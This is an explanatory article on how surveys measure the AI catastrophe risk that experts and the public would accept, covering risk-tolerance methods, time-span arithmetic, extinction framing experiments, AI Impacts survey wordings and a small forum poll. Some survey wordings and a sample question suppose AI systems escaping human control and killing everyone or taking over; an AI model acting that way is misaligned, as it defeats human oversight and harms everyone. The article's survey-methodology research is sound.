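# Measuring how much AI catastrophe risk experts and the public will accept

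## What a survey of acceptable AI risk measures

In a survey of acceptable AI risk, researchers ask people how high a probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for AI's benefits. Such surveys are a small part of the polling on AI. Most pollsters ask how likely people think a catastrophe is or how much it worries them, and those answers can differ greatly from the risk people would accept.

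A survey of acceptable AI risk measures risk tolerance, the highest probability of catastrophe that people say they would accept given stated benefits. This differs from a risk estimate, which is how likely they think the catastrophe is. For example, a woman might think there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone this century, but accept only a 0.01% chance if AI also brought cures for most diseases. Her estimate is 500 times her tolerance. Another person might also estimate 5% but accept 10% because he expects AI to end poverty. A survey that asked only for risk estimates would not show the difference between them.

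People in the field often use the informal term p(doom) for the probability a person gives to AI causing extinction, meaning the death of all humans, or a comparable disaster. A catastrophe is an event that kills very many people. Each research team sets its own threshold for "very many", so an estimate of catastrophe risk is hard to interpret without that threshold.

### What most polls about AI danger collect

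The best-known number in this area is an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them what probability they put on future advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted that question for the audience of an event at Harvard University. The audience, who had chosen to attend, gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began. An AI researcher who answered 5% may consider that risk outrageous or acceptable, and the answer doesn't show which.

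Polls of the general public are often vaguer still. The polling company Roy Morgan asked Australians in October 2025 whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 25% said yes. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could honestly say yes, as could someone who puts it at 60%. According to *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, about one in three Australians thinks AI is at least "moderately likely" to cause human extinction in the next 50 years, but that phrase doesn't specify a numerical probability. According to the Lowy Institute's *Artificial intelligence majority say risks outweigh benefits*, 64% of Australians think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up 12 points from 2024. That question comes closer to measuring acceptance because it compares risks with benefits, but it contains no probability, and respondents could be thinking mainly of job losses and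 deepfakes.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, by the psychologist Michael Noetel (2026), compares the AI risk the public will tolerate with the risk experts estimate. Half of the 933 Australians surveyed would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and nearly all wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Expert forecasters put the risk at 2% to 12% by 2100. This gap can support a policy argument, but it does not show that those Australians believe they already face more risk than they would accept, because the estimates and the tolerances come from different people.

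### Who has wanted a figure

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and finds that public agencies in all four commonly define the acceptable level of risk by weighing the technology's benefits against its possible harms. Companies then have to prove that they meet it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to show that the chance of core damage is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and that the chance of a large radioactive release is below one in a million. French regulators set the limit for reactor failure ten times lower than the American one. The British regulator relies less on numbers and requires operators to reduce risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

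No settled figure exists for AI. Behrens and Özcan describe a system that rests mainly on developers' voluntary commitments, with loosely defined danger signs and responses, so people who want a figure tend to want something firmer. Noetel uses his results to argue for mandatory safety testing and independent audits. Economists want a figure for a different reason. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) first collects estimates: forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus attribute about 3 percentage points of extinction risk by 2100 to AI, and the philosopher Toby Ord about 10. It then calculates the largest probability of doom that a benevolent planner acting for society would tolerate for the sake of faster growth. The answer comes from a model whose assumptions about what people value may not match what people say when asked.

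### Watching what people do and asking what they want

Researchers can find out what risk a society accepts in two ways. They can infer it from people's actual choices (revealed preference) or ask people what they would choose (stated preference).

The American engineer Chauncey Starr took the first route in 1969. He wanted criteria for national decisions about large technologies, and he thought he could derive them from accident statistics because he believed society had, by trial and error, reached a roughly optimal balance between the risk and benefit of each activity. He began with miners, whose accident rates seemed to rise with roughly the third power of their wages. He then estimated deaths and monetary benefits for a few everyday activities and saw the same pattern, in which people accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that the public accepts risks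 about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit.

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reanalyzed the same data and contradicted these results. A miner in no danger would still earn a wage, so only the part above basic pay can count as compensation for risk. When Otway and Cohen subtracted two dollars an hour for basic pay, the cubic relationship became nearly linear. For voluntary activities the best fit was a power of 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on four points, and Starr had given no benefit figure for one of them, natural hazards; without it the fit was roughly a sixth power. The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risk crossed, which left little support for a constant factor of 1,000 between them. The estimated benefit of electricity also depended on the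 method. Starr valued it at about $1,000 per American, but another reasonable calculation gives about $100.

Doubts of this kind led Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues to ask people directly, in a 1978 study called "How safe is safe enough?". They surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Each person rated either the risks or the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, such as bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Everyone then said whether each one was acceptable as it was, should be safer, or could be riskier, and by what factor. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one that was "good enough", meaning that more safety would not be worth the cost.

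The researchers divided the perceived risk of an activity by how many times safer people said it would have to be, and called the result its acceptable risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the procedure online in 2013 (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). Their respondents gave motor vehicles a perceived risk of 50 and said, on average, that vehicles would have to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable risk is 50 divided by 7.9, or 6.3.

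In 1978, half of all the judgments were that the activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was acceptable, and 10% that it could be riskier. People also tolerated somewhat more risk from activities they rated as more beneficial. This agrees in direction with Starr, but the correlations were modest (0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups). When Fox-Glassman and Weber later surveyed 75 people, about two thirds of the judgments were "acceptable", and they found no link between acceptable risk and benefit. Their sample was small and more varied than the Oregon one, and many of the 30 activities had become safer in the meantime, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from people's standards. Every question about trading AI risk for cures depends on the idea that people will accept more risk for more benefit, which has weaker survey support than one might expect.

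The methods disagree mostly because Starr took existing levels of risk as evidence of consent, whereas people say, when asked, that they do not consent to many of those levels. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, describe a consistent finding that people see the current risks of most activities as unacceptably high and are not satisfied with the balance that markets and regulators have struck. Behaviour might mislead for several reasons. Someone who drives to work because there is no bus reveals little about how much risk from driving he finds acceptable. People also act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk shown in accident records. And as Otway and Cohen noted, Americans travelled by car about seven times more over a period in which their disposable income rose about fourfold, so rising wealth could explain much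 of what looked like growing acceptance of a falling risk.

Surveys have the opposite weakness. A respondent who demands cars eight times safer does not have to drive more slowly. Instructions can remind people that safety requires trade-offs, as the 1978 instructions did, but respondents still do not have to make them.

The two approaches also differ on what makes a risk tolerable. Starr singled out whether people take it on voluntarily. Slovic and colleagues report that familiarity, control, knowledge, fairness and the potential for mass death also matter. An AI catastrophe rates poorly on most of these factors, which is a reason to expect low tolerances. However, none of the 30 items from 1978 could have killed everyone.

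Revealed preference offers very little evidence about how much AI catastrophe risk people accept, because human extinction has no accident record and most people have never made a choice that bears on it. The closest evidence is the behavior of the heads of AI companies, some of whom give a high probability of disaster and keep building AI. Researchers have to ask everyone else what risk they would accept.

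The 1978 question, however, needs adapting for AI. "How many times safer should it be?" works when people roughly agree on how dangerous the thing is now, and they don't agree about AI. If two people both answer "a hundred times safer", but one thinks the present risk is 5% and the other thinks it is 0.1%, they would accept risks of 0.05% and 0.001%, a fifty-fold difference.

### Five ways of putting the question

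Researchers who study AI have used five kinds of question instead. The wordings here are invented, to show the form of each.

- Name a number: "If AI doubled everyone's income, what is the highest chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 that you would accept?"
- Compare with a familiar technology: "Should advanced AI be safer than driving a car, about as safe, or is it acceptable for it to be less safe?"
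- Trade risk for a benefit or a delay: "If waiting 15 years for advanced AI cut the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from 2% to 0.2%, would you wait?"
- Choose a pace: "Should companies develop more powerful AI faster than today, at the same speed, more slowly, or not at all?"
- Choose a policy: "Would you support or oppose a law requiring a government licence to train the most powerful AI systems?"

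Asking respondents for a number is the only way to get their risk tolerance directly, but it is also the hardest question for them to answer, since few people have ever had reason to choose between 0.1% and 0.001%. Respondents can compare AI risk with the risk of driving without giving a number, but the researcher then has to look up how dangerous driving is and assume that respondents had a similar figure in mind.

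A survey question that offers a benefit in exchange for a risk puts a bound on a person's tolerance for that risk. Someone who refuses a 1% chance of extinction in return for a cure for cancer has a tolerance below 1% for that benefit, but it could be 0.9% or zero. Researchers can plot a tolerance curve by offering different levels of risk to different people and recording the share who accept each one. A question about delay instead measures how long a person would wait for a particular cut in risk. Someone who would rather wait may still accept the higher risk if waiting is impossible.

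Questions about pace and policy don't measure what probability of catastrophe a person would accept. Someone may want slower development because she worries about jobs, or oppose a licence because she distrusts the government, and have the same tolerance for catastrophe in either case. The answers are still useful for checking stated tolerance. If someone says she would accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and also wants development to speed up, either she thinks the risk is tiny or she did not mean the number.

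### Per year, per system, in total

People can't judge whether a probability is acceptable without knowing the time span it covers. "A 1% chance of catastrophe" could mean this year, this century or ever, and respondents who aren't told will each assume their own span. Estimates of the risk are also hard to compare because they cover different periods. The Roy Morgan question covers two decades, and Noetel's forecasters look to 2100. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, more than 270 experts gave probabilities of catastrophe for 2025 to 2030. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a question with no end date.

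Converting an annual risk into a total takes one formula. If the chance of catastrophe is p each year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of catastrophe at some point is whatever remains:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A risk of 0.1% a year gives a total risk of about 7.2% (1 − 0.999⁷⁵) over 75 years, roughly the time left in this century. Adding the yearly risks would give 7.5%, which is slightly too high because the catastrophe can happen only once. At 1% a year, the total over the same period is about 53%, far below the 75% that addition would give.

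This matters for the woman who estimates the risk at 5% and would tolerate 0.01%. If both numbers cover the whole century, the risk she sees is 500 times the risk she would accept. But if she took the question about acceptance to mean risk per year, her 0.01% comes to about 0.75% over 75 years, and the risk she sees is only about seven times the risk she would accept, though her answers are the same.

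The formula assumes the same risk every year, but AI risk may vary. If most of the danger falls in the few years when systems first become more capable than people, an annual rate averaged over a century will be too low for those years and too high for the rest. Asking respondents about the total risk up to a fixed date avoids this problem and is probably safer.

A limit on the risk from each AI system doesn't determine the total risk. Suppose a regulator allowed each new system a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If developers release 100 such systems and the dangers are independent, the total risk is about 9.5%. If all the systems share the same flaw, so that all or none are dangerous, the total stays at 0.1%. The true total is presumably somewhere in between, but respondents can't work out where. Nuclear regulators set limits per reactor-year, which combines risk per system with risk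 per year, and these limits look less strict when added up over many reactors and years. The American limit for core damage is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, so 100 reactors at that limit would have about a 53% chance of at least one such accident in 75 years. A country can recover from core damage in a reactor, so a regulator can accept that total, but the same limit applied to extinction risk from 100 AI systems would give the same 53% chance of human extinction over 75 years.

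## Describing the catastrophe to respondents

Besides a time span, a question about acceptable risk needs a clearly described event, and researchers' thresholds for a catastrophe differ widely. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that MIT's expert survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, so a cyberattack that cost $101 billion and killed nobody would qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters, asked in 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's reprint of a *Bloomberg* article. That is roughly 800 million people, or 800 times MIT's threshold for deaths. Both surveys asked for risk estimates, but the definition also matters when asking about tolerance, because someone could reasonably accept a 1%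 chance of the event MIT described and refuse a 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity.

### How much worse extinction seems than near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was worse than the step from peace to 99%, because extinction also ends humanity's future. The Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) recounts that he expected most people to disagree.

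Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction on 2,507 people, who were Oxford students or members of the British and American public. They first checked that people want extinction prevented. Of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad, and the average rating of how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

For the main experiment, the researchers replaced Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations of its own, and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between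 80% and 100%. Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans chose the difference between 80% and 100%, which the researchers counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants, chosen at random, saw one of four altered versions:

- Zebras: the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- Sterilization: 80% or 100% of people become unable to have children.
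- Reminder: the instructions ask participants to consider long-term consequences, and point out that humanity could recover from losing 80% of people but has no future after losing everyone.
- Utopia: unless everyone dies, humanity goes on to a very long future without war, crime or depression, even after a catastrophe that kills 80%.

The table gives the share of respondents who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The students saw only the plain and utopia versions.

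| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, which are nearly as great when 80% of people die as when everyone does, and don't think about the lost future unless something prompts them to. The evidence for the role of suffering is a little weaker, because the American result for sterilization narrowly missed statistical significance. The student figures also need some care, because a third of the students who saw the plain version ranked the outcomes in a different order and so didn't answer the main question.

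People do seem to care whether humanity continues when asked about it directly. In the conference poster *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that participants preferred a small humanity that lasts longer, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner.

If people weigh an outcome by multiplying its probability by its badness, these judgments imply how much risk they would accept. Someone who would accept a 1% chance of the catastrophe that kills 80% of people should accept a 0.8% chance of extinction if she counts only deaths, because extinction is then 1.25 times as bad. If she finds extinction uniquely bad in the researchers' sense, it is more than twice as bad as losing 80% of people, and she should accept less than a 0.5% chance. Most of the public would be between 0.5% and 1%, so the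 word "extinction" should lower their tolerance less than a survey's author might expect. This is an inference, because the participants never said what probability they would accept.

Schubert and colleagues recruited 71 people who named reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanent ruin for humanity) as their most important cause. Of those who answered the main question on the plain version, 86% found extinction uniquely bad with no prompting. People who work on AI risk often come from the same circles, and when they write "human extinction" in a survey, they may have the loss of all future generations in mind while most respondents are thinking about the deaths.

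The utopia version resembles the questions in which researchers offer cures and wealth in return for some risk from AI, but in the experiment the good future arrives unless everyone dies, while in those questions it arrives only if someone builds the AI. Describing the benefits of AI generously could therefore raise people's tolerance for risk, because the reward is larger, or lower it, because extinction would destroy more. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

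### Extinction beside other problems

People also seem to care less about extinction when the question mentions other goals. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans whether reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", and 63% agreed. When another 251 Americans ranked eight social goals, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

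The researchers then asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to become the top priority. The median American answer was 30%, while the median estimate of the actual likelihood was 5%. In a Chinese sample of 143 people, the figures were 40% and 15%. The 30% is not a measure of risk tolerance, because a person can think that 5% is far too high and still want the government to deal with hospitals first.

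The 30% figure also depends on which questions come before it. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. That lowered the median answer for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. It did not change how they would divide resources between extinction and other problems, which is the preference the number was supposed to express. Researchers who ask for an acceptable probability of extinction should expect the answer to shift about as much, and should report which questions came before it.

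Respondents also imagined different events when they read the same words. About half pictured a sudden extinction and half a gradual one, and most assumed a great deal of suffering. They judged a painful extinction worse than a painless one. Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction in general, with examples such as nuclear war, an asteroid and advanced AI, so their figures can't be read as views on AI. They call for studies that compare this general framing with a single named cause.

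### Three wordings for AI researchers

The closest comparison of this kind for AI comes from the survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5%. AI Impacts, a research organization in California, ran the survey in 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The survey gave each respondent one of three wordings at random. Because the three groups otherwise differ only by chance, a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording. All three wordings asked for the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but they differed in the cause and the time span. All the figures are risk estimates.

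| Cause and time span | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no end date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no end date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Researchers who read about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while those who read about AI advances in general gave 5%. This is odd, because deaths from losing control of advanced AI are also deaths caused by AI advances, so they can't be more likely than the broader category. The 2022 survey had the same split. Perhaps naming a cause makes the event easier to picture.

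Adding the 100-year limit did not change the median and lowered the mean by less than two points. AI researchers may expect nearly all of the danger within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

None of the wordings was limited to extinction. In Grace (2025), *FAQ*, the survey's lead author says the team was interested in any scenario that amounts to the end of humanity, including ones that leave people alive. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents put on literal extinction, but says their written comments suggest it may be a small share. Headlines about a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity therefore overstated what the survey measured.

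A later round shows how hard it is to compare surveys with different wording. AI Impacts questioned another 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to the general wording had risen to 10%, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A year of AI progress thus raised the median as much as mentioning lost control had in 2023. The Harvard survey, which produced a much higher average, used the general wording with the word "unimpeded" added in parentheses. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the added word, a self-selected audience and a different answer format among the possible reasons for the high figure, but the data can't separate their effects.

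### The dispute over the questions

Some AI researchers objected to the 2023 questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He argued that many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear AI, and that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

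He is right about one of the questions, which had respondents assume that such machines would exist before they gave a probability for "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. The median answer was also 5%. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that the machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance of extreme harm if they do, would answer 10% although her overall estimate is 5%. But the three extinction wordings don't include this assumption.

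Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism, and that the scenarios left unclear what the AI could do and when. The loss-of-control wording does name a broad cause, but doesn't explain how everyone would die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a detailed mechanism matters a great deal for estimating the chance of extinction, because a process that destroys the world's institutions would still need some further means of killing every survivor.

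AI Impacts' published reply mostly addresses a different suspicion, that the question had been answered by only a few people, who were worried about AI. Critics had noticed that about a quarter of respondents answered the 100-year wording and assumed that the rest had skipped it. Grace points out that the others had received one of the other two wordings, and that 95% of all respondents answered one of the three. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question belonged to the least worried group, the median would still be 5%. Researchers who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%.

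That is a good answer to the charge that respondents skipped the question. It is less conclusive about the 85% of invited researchers who never replied. Grace grants that their absence may have left some bias, although the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". The answer also doesn't address van Erven's objection, because a well-chosen sample can still respond to a vague question.

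Dietterich's objection mostly doesn't apply to questions about risk tolerance. A person who thinks AI could never kill everyone can still say what chance of it he would accept, just as someone can set a price for a house he doesn't expect to sell. Dietterich also doubted that respondents do a careful risk analysis, but they don't need one to say what risk they would accept. His complaint about the assumption that someone will build the machines still applies, because respondents who can't choose a world without them have nothing to accept the risk in exchange for.

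Van Erven's objection applies more fully to questions about acceptable risk. When the survey supplies the probability, or asks for the highest one a person would accept, respondents need to know what would happen to people. They don't need to know how it would happen, because they aren't judging how likely it is. Someone might tolerate a 2% chance that humans permanently lose political power to machines but only a 0.01% chance that everyone dies. If the question combines the two outcomes, as all the AI Impacts wordings do, that person's answer won't show how much of either risk they would accept.

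### Rewriting a vague question

Almost anyone could answer yes to the survey question "Is some risk from AI acceptable?", because every technology carries some risk. Researchers can fix the question by specifying five things.

1. The outcome. "Extinction" should mean that no human being is left alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a catastrophe could kill billions and still fall short of this, and that the collapse of civilization doesn't imply it either. Permanent loss of power to machines needs a question of its own.
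2. The death toll. Some respondents will picture survivors when they read "extinction", so the question should say that every person dies. A survey about a smaller catastrophe should give a number, such as one person in ten.
3. The time span. "Before the end of 2100" makes the answer a total instead of a yearly rate.
4. Who bears the risk. People who think only of AI's users may treat the danger as voluntary. The question should say that it falls on everyone, including people who had no say.
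5. What happens if nobody builds the AI. Without this, one respondent will compare the gamble with life today and another with a world in which a rival country builds the same systems anyway. Other dangers would also remain, and someone who expects AI to reduce them has a reason to accept more risk from it.

The question also has to state a benefit. A version that covers all of this might read:

> Suppose an international agreement could settle whether anyone builds AI systems that do every job better than people. If companies build them, most cancers will be curable by 2050. There is also some chance that, before the end of 2100, the systems will escape human control and kill everyone on Earth, including people who had no say in the decision. If nobody builds them, AI will stay as capable as it is today, cancer research will continue at its present pace, and the dangers from war and disease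 will not change. What is the highest chance of everyone dying at which you would still want companies to build these systems?

The new question is far longer than the original, and some respondents will reject its premises, most likely the idea that an international agreement could hold. Researchers could test how much a detail matters by changing it for a random half of the sample, as AI Impacts did with cause and time span. If half the respondents read "one person in ten" instead of "every person on Earth", those who care only about the number of deaths should accept a chance about ten times higher.

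## Asking people to name an acceptable probability

No national poll appears to have asked people directly for the highest chance of extinction from AI that they would accept. The only known poll to ask this ran on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can, and between five and seven people answered.

### The Effective Altruism Forum poll

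The poll was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person. Participants first picked the mildest outcome they would call doom. About 80% of the 21 who answered did not count disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, as doom. Participants then estimated the probability of mass deaths, of disempowerment and of doom overall, and the median was 15% for each. The last question asked, "At what P(doom) is it unacceptable to develop AGI?" The median answer was 1%. Because the question asked for the lowest unacceptable probability, an answer of 1% implies a tolerance just below that.

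With so few answers, one more participant could have moved the median a long way. The participants were also self-selected, and a few probably came from LessWrong, a related forum with a strong interest in AI risk. The published summary doesn't give the share who answered zero. These answers don't establish 1% as the tolerance of the forum's users, let alone the public's.

The question also left a lot for participants to decide. It specified no end date or particular benefit, but listed things to consider, such as whether a good outcome would let people live indefinitely and whether a temporary pause in development might become permanent. Participants also used their own definitions of doom. One put the limit at 80%, but mostly had in mind a fairly mild AI takeover that might still end poverty and aging, and wanted developers to pause on reaching AGI to reduce the risk. That answer isn't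 directly comparable to a 1% from someone who had extinction in mind.

### Does any number amount to accepting deaths?

One commenter on the poll objected to naming any number, because doing so amounts to saying how many people you are willing to kill on average. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. The commenter thought that a million expected deaths and a billion were both monstrous, and that no benefit, whether immortality or an end to factory farming, could make either acceptable. The commenter also thought that no one may decide alone to gamble with everybody's life.

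The reply was that refusing AGI would also lead to deaths, since billions of people will die in the coming decades without it and AGI might save many of them just by ending poverty. It might also prevent other disasters, such as an engineered pandemic. If the chance of extinction from other causes this century is above 0.01%, a world without AGI carries risk too. The reply also raised the question of whether, if the objection is only to one group deciding for everyone, a vote at the United Nations would make the gamble acceptable, even at the 33% chance of doom that one economics paper had found growth could justify.

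The commenter's arithmetic is right, but it doesn't by itself rule out every probability above zero, because the same calculation applies to not building AGI. Suppose AGI had a 1% chance of killing everyone but removed a 2% chance that a pandemic would. Building it would then halve the expected deaths. Rejecting it anyway requires a moral rule, for example that causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, or that nobody may impose such a danger on people who haven't agreed to it. Many people hold rules like these, which give them a good reason to answer zero.

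The reply depends on AGI saving the lives, and nobody knows whether it would. It also compares building AGI now with never building it. If developers could build it more safely 20 years later, the loss from waiting would be the deaths AGI could have prevented in those 20 years, a much smaller number.

### Questions that come close

Other projects have asked similar questions without producing a usable figure. Visitors to the website *Should we build ASI* vote on whether to build artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. They read that there is a 90% chance of utopia, in which every disease is cured and everyone is richer than today's richest person, and a 10% chance that everyone dies. It would be built only if a majority voted yes. The question is clear about the outcome, the benefit and who decides. But every visitor sees the same 10%, so the votes can't show what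 lower risk, if any, the people who vote no would accept. The site also cites estimates of 10% to 20% from AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and from Elon Musk, which may make 10% look ordinary.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements, but didn't ask them to name an acceptable probability. The experts reached no consensus on how to justify specific limits on AI risk. One statement was that limits should be based on people's preferences, but researchers have hardly measured those preferences.

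Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* offers the most complete list of risk levels, but its respondents were 50 AI models, so the results don't show what people would accept. It asked at what risk of catastrophe a worldwide pause in AI development would be better than continuing. The options ran from "Never" through bands such as 1–10% and 0.1–1% to "Even 1 in a million chance is unacceptable". People could use a list like this without having to think up a number, but the bands are wide. Of the 47 votes, 25 went to 1–10%, a band whose ends differ tenfold.

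### An open number or a yes/no answer

Researchers can ask members of the public to name an acceptable probability, or show them a probability and ask whether they would accept it. In the second method, a computer picks each respondent's probability at random, so one might see 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million.

Letting respondents enter any number gives the researcher the most information about each person and doesn't suggest an answer. But people find it hard to choose a number, and entry errors can distort the results. Participants in *Public opinion about existential risk* typed their estimates of extinction risk into a text box that allowed numbers above 100. Small entries are a bigger problem when asking about acceptable risk, because someone who types "0.01" could mean 0.01% or 1%.

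*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) used a slider to collect estimates of extinction risk. The slider ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 1%, so a person who wanted to say 0.1% had to choose between 0% and 1%. It also started at 0%, so some zeros may have come from people who never touched it.

Answering yes or no is easier than naming a probability because it works like a vote. Randomly assigning the risk levels also lets researchers check whether people paid attention to the number. Grace uses similar logic on the AI Impacts survey, where a 5% chance of disaster within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance over all time. The share of people who accept a risk should never rise as its probability rises. If clearly more people accept 1 in 100 than 1 in 10,000, something other than the probability is affecting their answers.

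But each yes/no answer gives only a bound on the probability a person will accept, so the survey needs several levels and a large sample. If 1,000 respondents are split among four levels, 250 answer at each, and a share near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, compared with about three if all 1,000 had named a number. Researchers can narrow the bounds with a second question, such as asking someone who has just refused 1 in 100 about 1 in 1,000, but the first question may influence the second answer.

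The yes/no procedure is probably better for the general public, because a rough answer that people understand is more useful than a precise one they made up. Asking for a number suits specialists who are used to probabilities and too few to split into groups.

### Reading a tolerance curve

Suppose a polling company asks 1,000 adults whether they would accept a chance of human extinction by 2100 in return for cures for most cancers. It randomly assigns each person one of four probabilities. All the figures are invented. The chart below shows the tolerance curve on its side, with the risk falling tenfold from each row to the next. Each square stands for 5% of respondents.

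```
Chance of extinction    Share who accept it
1 in 10                 ■ 5%
1 in 100                ■■■ 15%
1 in 1,000              (not asked)
1 in 10,000             ■■■■■■■ 35%
1 in 100,000            (not asked)
1 in 1,000,000          ■■■■■■■■■■ 50%
```

The median tolerance is the highest risk that at least half of the respondents accept, which here is 1 in a million.

The mean is harder to calculate because nobody gave an exact limit. The researcher can subtract to find the share of people whose limit lies between two levels. If 15% accept 1 in 100 and 5% accept 1 in 10, then 10% have a limit between the two. Counting each group at its lowest possible limit gives a lower bound for the mean.

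| Group | Share | Counted as | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 1 in 10 | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Accept 1 in 100 but not 1 in 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Accept 1 in 10,000 but not 1 in 100 | 20% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| Accept 1 in a million but not 1 in 10,000 | 15% | 0.0001% | 0.000015% |
| Refuse all four | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | about 0.6% |

The lower-bound mean of the answers is about 0.6%, some 6,000 times their median. Five percent of respondents account for 0.5 of those 0.6 percentage points. If a few of them misread the question or clicked at random, most of the mean could come from mistakes.

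The mean also depends heavily on which levels the researcher picked. If the company had also asked about a 50% chance of extinction and 2% had accepted, the lower bound would have risen to 1.4%, although nobody's opinion had changed. For the original four levels, counting each group at the highest limit its members could have gives an upper bound of 6.2%, so the true mean could be anywhere between 0.6% and 6.2%.

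Researchers should report the median, together with the share who accept each level. An extinction risk falls on everyone at once, so a society has to settle on one level, and the median is the highest that would win a majority vote. The curve suggests that only about 17% of people would accept a 0.6% risk, but if the company reported 0.6% as the risk that people accept on average, readers might think that most people would agree to it.

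The median is also imprecise in this example because it falls on the lowest level tested, where the margin of error is six points. If the true share at 1 in a million were 56%, the median would be nearly 4 in a million. If it were 44%, the median would be below 1 in a million, and the survey couldn't show how far below. Adding a level at 1 in a billion would help locate it. Using the median also means applying majority rule, which is only one way to choose an acceptable level. Someone who thinks that an extinction risk needs the consent of nine people in ten would find no acceptable level on this curve.

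### What a zero can mean

Half of the invented sample refused even a 1 in a million risk. If they had been asked to name their own number, many would presumably have typed zero, possibly for quite different reasons.

Some people who answer zero would mean it as a considered limit. For example, a woman who is content with life as it is may decide that cancer cures aren't worth any chance of everyone dying. Others would mean a number too small to bother writing down, such as one in a billion. Still others would be following a moral rule, like the forum commenter's, that forbids gambling with people's lives whatever the odds or the reward.

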